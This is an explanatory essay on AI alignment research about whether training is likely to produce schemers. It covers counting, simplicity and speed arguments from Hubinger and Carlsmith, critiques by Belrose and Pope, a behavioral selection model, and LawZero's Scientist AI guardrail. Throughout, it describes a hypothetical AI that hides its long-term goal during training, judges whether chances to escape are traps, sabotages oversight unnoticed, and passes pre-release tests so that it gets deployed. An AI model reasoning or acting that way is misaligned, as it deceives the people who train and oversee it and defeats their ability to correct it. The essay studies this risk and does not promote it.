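A system could do well in training because it has the goal its developers intended, or because it has a different goal and expects good performance to help it achieve that goal later. The second kind of system is called a schemer, and the goal it conceals is a hidden goal. Both kinds can behave identically in training, so the training objective need not favor either one. Some AI safety researchers argue that the inductive bias favors schemers, because far more goals lead to scheming or because schemers can have simpler goals.

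Much of this discussion concerns reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts the weights to increase a reward (a score for the system's actions) instead of lowering a prediction loss. Different weights can earn the same reward, just as they can reach the same loss, so the question of which ones training selects arises here too.

### Three models that behave the same in training

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, compared three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly in training. Hubinger assumed that training tasks will eventually become so varied that a model has to understand exactly what its developers want. In the video game where the agent learned to move right, for example, developers can keep moving the target until an agent does well only if it heads for the target.

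All three models have this understanding, but their goals differ. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to that goal, such as "do whatever the developers want", and uses its knowledge of the world to work out what they want. A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, has a different long-term goal and does what the developers want so that training will not change that goal. Hubinger compares the models to three people who follow the Bible. Jesus shares God's values, Martin Luther studies the text to learn what he should do, and Blaise Pascal wants to stay out of hell.

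The path training takes may affect which of the three models it produces. Under high path dependence, similar training runs can end at very different models, much as in the view that the order of learning determines which predictor is selected. Under low path dependence, they all converge on the solution most favored by the inductive bias. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence in 2022, and cites as evidence the finding by Mingard and colleagues that SGD resembles random sampling.

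For high path dependence, he estimated how many changes gradient descent must make to reach each model and how much each change improves performance. Every path starts with proxies, which are rough goals that usually correlate with reward, such as moving right.

- To reach internal alignment, gradient descent has to perfect the proxies before the model learns about the training process. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for a complex goal, because correcting a nearly adequate proxy brings little improvement and most early gains come from learning about the world.
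- To reach corrigible alignment, it has to replace the proxies with a pointer, which then needs many corrections of its own. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if a human raised it.
- To reach deceptive alignment, it only has to make the proxies long-term. A model that wants coins forever, and understands training, can work out for itself that it should play along for now. The content of its goal then no longer affects its reward, so gradient descent has little reason to change it.

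This comparison depends on the length of each path and the improvement at each step, not on a count or a description length. Hubinger judged both rather than measuring them. Robert Kirk objected in a comment on the talk that making a goal long-term may not be a small change, since the model must already be able to plan that far ahead.

In the low path dependence case, Hubinger used two measures: how much code it takes to write down the model's algorithm (simplicity) and how much computation it takes to run it (speed). He first estimated simplicity by counting the models in each class, since specifying some member of a larger class takes fewer bits. There is essentially one internally aligned model. There are more corrigibly aligned models, because different pointers can refer to the same goal, and a huge number of deceptively aligned ones, because they can have almost any goal.

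He also gave a version based on description length, which splits a model into parts:

complexity of model = world knowledge + planning procedure + goal.

The first two terms are about the same for all three models. The internally aligned model also has to encode the whole intended goal, the corrigibly aligned model has to encode a pointer to it, and the deceptively aligned model has to encode only the simplest possible long-term goal. As the intended goal becomes more complicated, the internally and corrigibly aligned models become more complex but the deceptively aligned one does not, so Hubinger concludes that simplicity eventually favors deception.

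Kirk replied that a deceptively aligned model also has to represent the training objective to behave as if it were aligned. If world knowledge already includes a pointer to that objective, an aligned model can use the same pointer as its goal, which adds little complexity.

Hubinger does not know how large the advantage is. An advantage of 10 bits, a factor of about 1,000, might be fairly easy to overcome, but one of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different kind of training.

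### The strict and hazy counting arguments

Carlsmith (2023) examines the premises more closely in *Scheming AIs*. He assumes that the system is goal-directed, meaning it makes and carries out plans using a model of the world. A schemer must also understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must care about what happens after the episode, the period over which training rewards the consequences of its actions. And it must expect that earning reward now will give it or other AIs more power later.

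The usual reason for this last expectation is that performing well protects the system's goal from being changed. Carlsmith is unsure that this works. Training continues to adjust the weights, which may also change the goal. If every long-term goal leads to the same behavior, the goal could drift, much as SGD moved among equally good weights in the copying problem. The system may also be too unlikely to gain power, or gain it too late, for the strategy to be worthwhile. If these doubts are correct, scheming makes sense for fewer goals, which lowers the count.

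If scheming does make sense for most long-term goals, the counting argument goes as follows:

1. A system that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the system must want gold coins within the episode, something that almost always coincides with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can want almost anything in the long term, such as paperclips, staples or happiness.
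3. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore earn high reward.
4. Other things equal, training will probably select a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. The move from step 3 to step 4 is valid if SGD is about equally likely to select any of the individual models that earn high reward. But SGD might favor one class of models over another. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we might guess Chinese, but the count is much weaker evidence if Bob may prefer Mexican food.

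Counting goals can give very different results from measuring their shares of weight space, as the volume-based view does. For the unit with two binary inputs, counting functions would have poorly predicted even the results of drawing weights at random. Carlsmith acknowledges that the space of goals is not well defined and may be infinite, so a proper version of the argument would need to weight goals rather than literally count them. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a later post on the same question, objected that counting arguments are invalid unless they rest on the actual bias of neural networks. Critics add that counting all functions equally would predict that networks overfit, since most functions that fit the training data fail on new data.

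Even a very lopsided count might not matter much if training pushes against schemers. Suppose that, among goals that earn high reward, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. Carlsmith notes that if each step of gradient descent at least halved the remaining goals, 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and large training runs have far more steps than that. But this only works if something distinguishes schemers from non-schemers during training, and reward can't do so if both earn exactly the same amount.

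Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument, though he describes it as unprincipled and informal. The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a good reason to think training avoids them all, we should assign substantial probability to getting a schemer. This version assumes only that we don't know of a strong bias against schemers, not that SGD treats individual models equally, so it doesn't give a specific probability.

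### Two ways simplicity could matter

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could influence training. It could contribute to reward, because a simpler goal uses fewer of the network's parameters (its weights) and leaves more for skills that earn reward. Or it could be an extra criterion, so that training favors the simpler of two models even when they earn the same reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly separates selection for the consequences of behavior from implicit priors.

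Only the extra criterion is a preference among models with equal reward. If a simpler goal frees parameters that the model uses to get more reward, the two models do not have equal reward.

Carlsmith mainly measures an algorithm's simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses to encode it, while Hubinger measures it by the algorithm's length when rewritten as code. Like Sterkenburg, Carlsmith warns against calling something simple merely because it is probable.

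As evidence that simplicity might be an extra criterion, he mentions the finding by Mingard and colleagues that randomly initialized networks tend to compute simple functions. But those experiments measured the complexity of a network's table of outputs, not of its goal. A schemer has no obvious advantage by that measure, because its full table contains two patterns of behavior, one for training and another for real opportunities to gain power.

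The simplicity argument for schemers depends on the number of goals training can select from. Very many long-term goals would lead a schemer to behave well in training, so training can select the one that is easiest to encode. The goals that produce good behavior without scheming form a much smaller set, and all of them may be complicated.

### How many bits a simpler goal saves

To estimate the saving, Carlsmith starts with the number of parameters needed to represent a concept such as honesty. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters knows at least 10,000 such concepts and uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent them. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model.

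Even that is probably far too high, because a schemer also has to understand honesty and reward to perform well. The relevant quantity is the number of parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵. A string of 50 bits is enough to give each one its own address. If storing one bit takes one parameter, and the intended goal has an address of about average length, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters.

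Whether 50 bits is a lot depends on the role of simplicity. If simplicity matters only through its contribution to reward, 50 extra parameters in a trillion would make almost no difference. But if simplicity is an extra criterion, and training selects each algorithm with probability proportional to 2^(−bits), saving 50 bits multiplies the odds by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith does not assume that SGD works this way. Even if it did, a tiny improvement in loss would outweigh this advantage. In the Bayesian formula, 50 bits is about 35 nats, so with 10 trillion training examples, we calculate that a difference in loss of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹² per example would cancel it.

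The same example shows that counting and simplicity can be two estimates of the same quantity. If every concept has a 50-bit address, no schemer goal is shorter than the intended one, so no single schemer goal has a simplicity advantage. But if half of all concepts could motivate scheming, then under the 2^(−bits) rule they would together have half of the probability, while the intended goal would have one part in 10¹⁵. That advantage comes from the number of schemer goals, as in the counting argument, so it would be a mistake to treat the two arguments as independent evidence. Carlsmith gives the simplicity argument little weight beyond that of the counting argument.

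He also doubts what the argument predicts about schemers' goals. If training strongly favors simple goals and its path does not matter, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, just because hydrogen is the simplest target. If concepts that matter in training become easier to use as goals, as one could reply, this would also help non-schemers, because the intended goal and the reward matter most in training. Strong selection for simplicity would also keep changing a schemer's goal until it was as simple as possible, so scheming would not protect the original goal.

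### The cost of extra reasoning

Schemers have a disadvantage in speed because they have to do reasoning that other models can skip. A schemer has to work out that earning reward serves its long-term goal. It also has to check whether an opportunity to escape or take over is real or a trap set by its developers. If it tries to sabotage oversight in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith makes a rough calculation for a network with 1,000 layers that can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision to seek reward takes ten of them, and the network cannot start on its task until it has decided, scheming uses about 0.1% of the available steps. The estimates compare as follows:

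| Cost | Rough estimate | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Representing a complex goal from scratch | 1 million of 1 trillion parameters | 0.0001% |
| Pointing to a concept the model already has | 50 of 1 trillion parameters | 0.000000005% |
| Deciding to scheme | 10 of 10,000 steps | 0.1% |

A schemer avoids at most one of the first two burdens and takes on the third, so Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. But parameters and reasoning steps are different resources, and he has no measurement of how they trade off. The model might also do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it each time. Storing it in the weights would save some reasoning steps but make the model more complex.

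Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but doubts that training selects strongly for speed. Developers build larger models because these can run longer computations, which he thinks allows simpler algorithms that generalize better. He cites a machine translation experiment in which the smallest models that could fit the training data had the worst test loss, so a developer who insisted on the least computation would get a worse model. Carlsmith reports a reply from Rohin Shah that current models do not fit their training data, so this result may not apply to them. The experiment also varied the number of parameters, so it does not separate the effect of speed from that of simplicity.

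Another reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggested that slow reasoning can count against a model only by lowering its reward. Speed would then not be a separate criterion, and would matter only when computation is scarce enough for the extra steps to hurt performance. Developers could make those steps hurt performance more by putting models under time pressure or making traps harder to recognize. But Carlsmith warns that if training tolerates slightly imperfect performance, an effect of 0.1% may be too small to matter. The same is true of the even smaller benefit from simplicity.

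Some non-schemers may do well on both measures. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking, or wanting reward for its own sake, as a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A reward-seeking system can also be misaligned, but it does not need a plan that extends beyond training.

### Finding a schemer along the way

If the path of training affects which model it produces, the result could be a schemer even though a direct comparison would favor another model. Carlsmith examines two such paths.

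In the first argument, a system acquires an ambitious long-term goal by accident, because pursuing it usually earns reward. For example, a system trained to collect gold coins might come to want gold things in general, with no time limit. When it later understands that it is in training, it starts earning reward to protect that goal. This argument does not need the goal to be simple, and it relies on counting only when it assumes that many of the goals that might emerge early would lead to scheming.

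Carlsmith thinks the weakest part is the claim that the early goal will be long-term and ambitious. Until the system understands training, such a goal lowers its reward whenever the system sacrifices something within the episode for a later benefit. Developers can also create situations designed to expose these goals. But they may not think of enough situations, and a system that has learned from large amounts of text may understand training before they finish testing it.

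The second route starts with a system that already understands training but whose goal does not quite earn the maximum reward. SGD then changes the goal to the nearest one that does. Because there are so many schemer goals, one of them is likely to be close. For example, removing the time limit from "gold coins in this episode" turns it into "gold coins".

SGD might not make this change, for several reasons. It moves in small steps that each have to increase the reward, and making a goal slightly more long-term may not do so. Earlier training has also probably brought the system close to the intended goal. If the system wants round gold things, learning to want gold coins may be as small a change as dropping the time limit. And if its aims are spread over many habits and rules of thumb, redirecting all of them toward the distant future could require extensive changes.

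This argument counts nearby goals. Carlsmith returns to the restaurant example. If there are 100 Chinese and ten Mexican restaurants within ten miles of Bob's house, the nearest one is probably Chinese, but it may not be if all the Chinese restaurants are in the same distant neighborhood. Schemer goals could all be far away in the same sense, because a system that cares only about the current episode needs a longer time horizon to reach any of them.

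Carlsmith has no measure of distance between goals comparable to the distance between weights in linear regression. He uses "nearest" to mean whichever change SGD would make, so the argument is difficult to test without observing what SGD does.

### How likely Carlsmith thinks scheming is

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that is goal-directed and understands its situation. He assumes that developers train it by standard methods, first to predict data and then with human feedback on long, varied real-world tasks. He counts it as a schemer if seeking power later is a substantial part of why it performs well. He says the number is a gut estimate rather than the result of a quantitative model.

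The hazy count is the main reason for raising the estimate. If scheming is a good strategy for most long-term goals, a great many goals would lead to it, and training could easily reach one. But scheming is also a very specific explanation of good performance, which lowers the estimate. It requires that the system ended up with a long-term, ambitious goal despite its training, and that scheming gives it a good enough chance of power. He expects the risk to be higher for more powerful systems, and lower if developers use shorter tasks or test for bad goals before the system understands training.

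Hubinger's estimates, which he also asks readers not to take too seriously, depend heavily on the kind of training. He gives about a 90% chance that reinforcement learning in complex environments would eventually produce deceptive alignment if developers scaled it up indefinitely. If GPT-style language modeling is the first route to transformative AI, he gives about a 30% chance that some language models will be deceptively aligned.

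They also disagree about the role of the training path. Hubinger expects gradient descent to favor deception whether or not the path matters. Carlsmith guesses that a direct comparison would favor non-schemers because schemers have to do extra reasoning, so he thinks schemers are most likely to arise if SGD finds a suitable goal early and then gets stuck there.

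## The argument that indifference over goals is the wrong starting point

An argument with the same form as the strict counting argument predicts that neural networks almost never generalize, which is false. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) base their case against Carlsmith's report on this parallel. They put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's figure was 25%, though for a narrower class of systems.

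### Counting functions predicts overfitting

The parallel argument is that training should select a network that overfits, because far more functions overfit than generalize. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything outside its training data.

Belrose and Pope apply this reasoning to a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two numbers of up to four digits, using 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has about 430 million digits. If training were equally likely to select any of them, the network would answer a new problem correctly about once in 19,999 tries, but networks trained on this task do generalize.

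Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. The experimenters added a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a two-class test, where ordinary SGD reached 98.5%. Many of these networks were close in weight space to the path that SGD took, so ordinary training avoided bad solutions that were nearby.

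Ebenezer Dukakis objected in a comment on the essay that networks generalize today because researchers spent years developing ways to prevent overfitting. The first networks capable of scheming, he argued, might scheme by default, before anyone has developed comparable remedies. He is partly right, since people chose the architectures and starting weights, and poor choices can spoil generalization, as Mingard and colleagues found with tanh networks. But even randomly drawn networks generalize to some extent.

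Scheming is also harder to detect than overfitting. Developers can detect overfitting by testing a network on held-out data, and then change the training setup until it goes away, but a schemer would pass the same test. Belrose and Pope point out that training performance predicts test performance well even on fairly different test data, but a schemer could do well on that data too.

### What to treat as equally likely

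Both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favor some of them. The probabilities therefore depend on how one divides up the outcomes.

The unit with two binary inputs, from the section on volume, can illustrate this. Suppose an output of 1 means attempting to seize power. The first input is 1 when nobody is watching, and the second is 1 when an attempt would succeed. In each training example, at most one of these conditions holds, and the correct output is always 0. Two functions fit the data. One is "always 0", and the other is AND, which gives 1 only when both conditions hold. Suppose nine goals would lead a system to behave like AND, and only one would lead it to behave like "always 0".

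| What we treat as equally likely | Probability of AND |
|---|---|
| Each goal | 90% |
| Each function | 50% |
| Each draw of random weights | 5% |
| Each draw of random weights, with 0 and 1 swapped in the inputs | 13% |

A guess-and-check learner draws its weights at random, so for that learner the answer is 5% or 13%, depending on how the inputs are coded. The unit is far too simple to have goals, and these numbers are no guide to real systems. But they show why a count needs some justification from the selection process.

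Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether. They argue that it works for dice only because people build dice to land evenly. If we treated every orientation of a die as equally likely, we would expect it to come to rest on a corner.

Carlsmith replied that some reasoning of this kind seems unavoidable. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems sensible to give any particular resident about a one in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to be fair. Belrose answered that a detective should look for evidence such as demographic data, and that splitting the probability evenly over people makes sense only because the detective cares about individual people.

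Goals have no such natural unit. Nothing determines whether wanting staples and wanting steel staples are one goal or two, so Belrose's answer succeeds against any argument that treats each goal as equally likely.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agrees that counting functions fails, but thinks the essay makes a basic mathematical mistake by not counting the ways to implement each function. He gives the example of a learner choosing among programs that fit a set of points on a line. There may be only one line through the points, but many programs compute it, since one can add comments or other useless bits to the shortest program.

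Suppose every program is 100 bits long and all programs are equally likely. If 20 bits are enough to specify the line, the other 80 can take any values, so 2⁸⁰ programs compute it. If memorizing the points takes 60 bits and the remaining 40 determine the outputs elsewhere, there are 2⁴⁰ memorizing programs, each computing a different function. That makes about a trillion memorizing functions and only one line, but the line has about a trillion times as many programs as all the memorizing functions combined, so counting programs predicts generalization.

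Steven Byrnes argued in a later comment that the same accounting does not remove the worry about goals. It takes fewer bits to write "the goal is" and let random memory contents fill in the rest than to write "the goal is helpfulness". If a program has 40 bits of space for a goal and the intended goal fixes 20 of them, only about one program in a million has the intended goal. A preference for simple programs could therefore produce systems that generalize well but have the wrong goals.

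The overfitting parallel therefore fails as a general refutation, because counting programs does not lead to the false prediction that networks overfit. But the calculation doesn't show that schemers are likely. It assumes that the program has a separate place for a goal and that nearly anything written there produces a coherent long-term aim. It also assumes that turning this aim into good behavior during training takes no extra bits. If it took 20 more bits, the advantage in the example would disappear.

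Byrnes replies to this last point that people discussing powerful AI already assume a system capable of deception and long-term planning. Scheming therefore requires no additional ability, but it also requires a disposition to use that ability whenever the system is in training.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2024) accepts that counting weight settings would be more appropriate than counting functions, but he doubts that Hubinger was ever counting weight settings. Hubinger's talk counted essentially one internally aligned model, although a great many weight settings can compute the same function. Hubinger explains that the talk presented the argument at a very high level.

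They agree that nobody understands weight space well enough to carry out the count. Turner therefore thinks defenders of the counting argument have to estimate what volume of weight space leads to scheming. He considers an argument about abstract computer programs even less relevant than one that counts functions, because functions at least have something to do with neural networks. Belrose also doubts that the simplicity bias of networks has anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

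That doubt seems too strong, since Valle Pérez and colleagues found that output tables are compressible for the functions that random networks compute most often. But they studied the outputs of small networks, and nobody has shown a similar relationship for the goals of large ones. Hubinger and Byrnes have therefore described a count that could be valid, but they haven't shown what the result would be.

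Turner argues that counting arguments give almost no reason to expect a schemer from pretraining followed by light training on human feedback. He does not claim that scheming is impossible, and he sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Carlsmith's estimate concerns goal-directed systems trained on long, varied tasks, so the two positions overlap less than a reader might expect from the titles.

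### Carlsmith's appeal to ignorance

Carlsmith prefers a hazy version of the argument, which starts from ignorance about which goals SGD favors. Belrose and Pope respond that there also seemed to be many ways for a network to overfit, so the hazy version would still have led people to wrongly expect overfitting.

Carlsmith accepts that his reasoning would have given overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had evidence about it, and he thinks that would have been reasonable. He extends his story about Bob's dinner, in which Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and 100 Mexican ones. Suppose the city also has 1,000 cinemas and 100 golf courses, and we learn that Bob went golfing last week. A guess based on the number of cinemas would have been wrong, but we would still have little evidence about which kind of restaurant he chose.

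Good generalization would be evidence against scheming if it came from a preference in SGD that also disfavored schemers. Carlsmith therefore asks what property SGD favors that schemers lack. Similar behavior on training and test data doesn't obviously qualify, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both settings. If the property is simplicity, the question becomes whether schemers are simpler than non-schemers, which the simplicity argument already addresses.

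This reply shows that the absence of overfitting does not by itself make scheming unlikely. Ignorance about training's bias is a reason to investigate scheming, but it doesn't support any particular probability. Splitting the probability evenly between schemers and everything else gives scheming 50%, while splitting it evenly among schemers, reward-seekers, systems with the intended goal and systems with some other short-term goal gives 25%.

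Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, took a position between the two. He considers the strict argument very weak and the hazy one weak, but thinks "no evidence" overstates the case and 0.1% is too confident. Belrose replied that it is fair to describe negligible evidence as no evidence.

Barnett is mainly concerned that developers might accidentally reward scheming, for example through flawed training data. Refuting a counting argument doesn't rule this out. It also doesn't answer the two arguments about the path of training, which Carlsmith notes the essay omits.

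### Whether a network has a separate goal

One way to rescue the strict argument is to apply the principle of indifference only to the variable that explains the others, as the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter. If all side lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimeters, but if all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do. On Huemer's view, if side length explains volume, we should treat all side lengths as equally likely.

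If an AI's goal similarly explained its behavior, we could be indifferent over goals but not over functions. The counting argument for scheming would then survive even though the one for overfitting fails. Belrose and Pope try to rule this out by arguing that goals are not fundamental. They oppose a view they call goal realism, which they describe as a general-purpose engine with a "goal slot" that would pursue whatever the slot contained. On their own view, goal reductionism, a network learns many habits that different situations activate, and "goal" is our label for a pattern in the resulting behavior.

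They give two main reasons to doubt that training will produce a goal slot. Training a whole network on one task usually works better than assembling it from separate, reusable parts. They also quote Beren Millidge's argument that fully separating the goal from the engine that pursues it is inefficient, because the engine would have to retain information useful for any goal, even when it doesn't help with the current one.

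Even an explicit internal objective might not describe what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes surgical plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The chosen plan depends on the proposals as well as the classifier. With enough proposals, the system might tell staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, because that plan happens to get an extreme score. Belrose and Pope see no reason for it to select a plan to blackmail the hospital into canceling surgery, since that plan would not best match the features the classifier learned from past lawsuits.

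Carlsmith replied that explicit goals clearly explain some human behavior. For example, he might buy a plane ticket because he wants to go to New York and understands that the flight will get him there. He thinks that if AI systems reason about goals as people do, they are goal-directed enough for scheming to make sense. But he agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if their goals were only convenient descriptions of behavior.

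Belrose and Pope also criticize goal realism for assuming that every goal has precise content. One could equally describe a frog that snaps at flies as snapping at small black dots, and evolution could not favor one aim over the other if both always produced equally useful behavior. They conclude that evolution and SGD only have to select a mind that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet, not one with exactly the right inner goal.

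David Mathers commented that some pattern of firing neurons could be a real representation that makes the frog snap, even if there is no fact about whether it represents flies or dots. Vague content therefore doesn't show that goals have no physical basis.

The doubts about a goal slot weaken the strict argument, which needs goals to vary independently of everything else in the network. They also weaken Byrnes's example, in which random bits fill the space for a goal. But they do not rule out scheming. Belrose and Pope hold that two systems with different goals must behave differently in some possible situation. A schemer could satisfy this condition by behaving differently only when it has a real chance to gain power, and training may never include such a situation. Belrose later replied that the essay was not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals.

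### Do the known biases disfavor schemers?

Belrose and Pope briefly offer some direct evidence about inductive bias. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which might struggle with the chain of reasoning that scheming requires. They also argue that networks favor low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly. A schemer, by contrast, would have to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

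These are at least the kind of claims Carlsmith asked for. But a function's frequency depends on how the network represents its inputs. Adding "not" to an instruction barely changes the text, yet a useful language model must respond very differently. If a network represents "this is a test" as clearly as it represents "not", switching behavior on that basis need not be unusually difficult. The point about shallow networks is also weaker when a model can write out intermediate reasoning before it acts.

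They also argue that the simplicity argument would predict overfitting, because an overfitting network could output a constant outside its training data, which is simpler than outputting the correct answers. Carlsmith doubts that this parallel works, because fitting the training data and then switching to a constant elsewhere does not seem simple overall. His reply is persuasive, but a schemer's behavior contains a similar switch, so the simplicity argument for schemers has to be about the internal algorithm rather than the behavior. Carlsmith complains that discussions often leave the relevant notion of simplicity vague.

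### Selection by behavior

Mallen and Shlegeris (December 2025) take an intermediate position in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They divide a trained system into cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions lead to high reward. They define a motivation as a pattern that favors actions it predicts will bring about some result.

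This doesn't require a goal slot. A motivation can be as narrow as closing every bracket in a program, and one system can have many motivations that operate in different contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term to predict behavior, without claiming that the network contains a part structured like a goal or a belief.

Their main example is a coding agent whose reward combines the number of tests passed with a score from another model. In a simplified version of its training, where reward alone determines which patterns survive, three kinds of motivation can do equally well:

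| Motivation | Why it earns high reward | What it may do after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | It aims at reward, or at whatever else lets it keep its influence | Continue to follow whatever incentives apply |
| Scheming | It needs influence to achieve a long-term goal | Try to gain long-term power |
| A patchwork of narrow motivations | Together, they cover the situations in training | Vary widely, depending on the patchwork |

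The intended motivation can do worse than all three. If some of the tests contain errors, an agent that wants to write correct code will fail them, while a reward-seeker will give the wrong answers needed to pass. Selection by behavior can therefore disfavor the intended goal, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a counting argument.

But selection cannot distinguish between motivations that earn the same reward. To judge which of these training is likely to produce, Mallen and Shlegeris turn to implicit priors, their term for every influence on motivations other than selection by behavior. These include habits learned in pretraining, preferences for simplicity and speed, and the number of goals that lead to scheming. The large number of such goals favors schemers over fitness-seekers, while a preference for speed does the opposite. Pretraining on human text may make the intended motivation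 especially easy to learn.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the implicit priors favor the intended motivation over scheming by 1,000 to 1, and selection multiplies the odds of scheming by 100. The intended motivation is still ahead by 10 to 1. Selection doesn't change the odds between scheming and reward-seeking, so those odds depend entirely on the priors. Mallen and Shlegeris do not know those priors for advanced systems.

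Testing before release adds another kind of selection. Developers could credibly offer a system high reward for harmful behavior. A reward-seeker would take the offer and reveal itself, while a competent schemer would refuse in order to be released. If developers can't identify schemers by other means, repeated testing may remove reward-seekers and leave schemers. An incompetent schemer might mistake a test for a real opportunity and get caught.

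Mallen later clarified that the model is most useful in the short to medium term. It leaves out how a system might change its motivations by reflecting on them, which he thinks could be the main influence. He also expects a process like human cultural evolution to shape motivations after release, as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with each other. Neither process necessarily favors the motivations that training selected.

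### What each side would have to show

To restore the counting argument, its defenders would have to show that real training is more likely to produce schemers than other systems that earn about the same reward. Counting goals isn't enough, and even measuring the share of weight space under the initialization distribution may not be, because developers usually begin reinforcement learning from pretrained weights. Defenders would also have to account for the extra reasoning that schemers need and any reward they lose because of it.

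Lowering Carlsmith's 25% probability of scheming to near 0.1%, as some critics want, requires evidence about 330 times as likely if the system is not a schemer as if it is. Refuting the counting argument may justify a lower starting estimate, but it isn't evidence of that strength. Critics would need to identify a bias that they can measure without assuming the answer, and show that it works against schemers even when they earn full reward.

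Scherlis and Belrose made a relevant measurement on a small scale, finding that a poisoned image classifier occupied a smaller volume of weight space than the normal network. A comparable experiment could train language models to the same reward, some with a concealed long-term aim and some without, and measure how much weight space each kind occupies. It would also have to test whether ordinary training tends to reach the kind with the larger volume.

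## The argument that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss

Counting can also support the opposite conclusion, that training will almost never produce a dangerous system. If serious harm takes many coordinated wrong answers, then very few of the ways to be somewhat wrong are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues build a formal safety argument on this idea. Unlike the counting arguments for schemers, theirs doesn't require deciding what counts as one goal, because they measure how likely random starting weights are to produce each kind of predictor.

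### The Scientist AI design

The argument concerns Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025. Its core is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 0.05 probability that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training moves the predictor toward the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset and never rewards or penalizes it for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance.

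The system uses the same predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it estimates the probability of a specified harm with and without the release, and it withholds the answer if the difference is too large. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a probability of 55%, but it estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the system gives no answer. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that researchers were still building the system.

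### What a hidden agent costs in bits

Even a predictor that matched the posterior exactly could be dangerous if the posterior favored theories with a hidden agent. Such a theory would explain the data, but the agent's goals could influence the theory's predictions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this concern in 2016.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives two reasons to expect these theories to have low posterior probability. First, each extra bit in a theory's description halves the theory's prior probability. Adding 10 bits of instructions for an agent divides the prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate agent would need many more bits. Second, the agent would probably make the theory's predictions worse. In practice, a neural network with limited computation has to approximate those predictions, and any computation it uses to plan a takeover can't be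 used to fit the data.

The factor of 1,024 compares one theory with one rival. If every way of filling in the 10 bits described an agent with a different goal, the 1,024 theories together would have as much prior probability as the theory without an agent. As with Carlsmith's 50-bit estimate, a tiny improvement in fit could also outweigh the penalty. The argument also treats the agent as an addition to a theory that is already complete. If the shortest good explanation of the data contained an agent, the prior would favor that explanation. The paper calls for more research on this threat.

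Bengio and colleagues also reply that a posterior that gave weight to a malicious agent would give a high probability to the harm that agent would cause, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. To cause harm without triggering the guardrail, the trained predictor would have to depart from the posterior and underestimate the risk. Their 2026 theorem is about such departures.

### A bound for imperfect predictors

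Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor, so any predictor that reaches the minimum gives the same answers as the posterior. If the posterior is safe enough behind its guardrail, that predictor is too. But a finite training run will not reach the minimum exactly, and above it many different predictors have the same loss.

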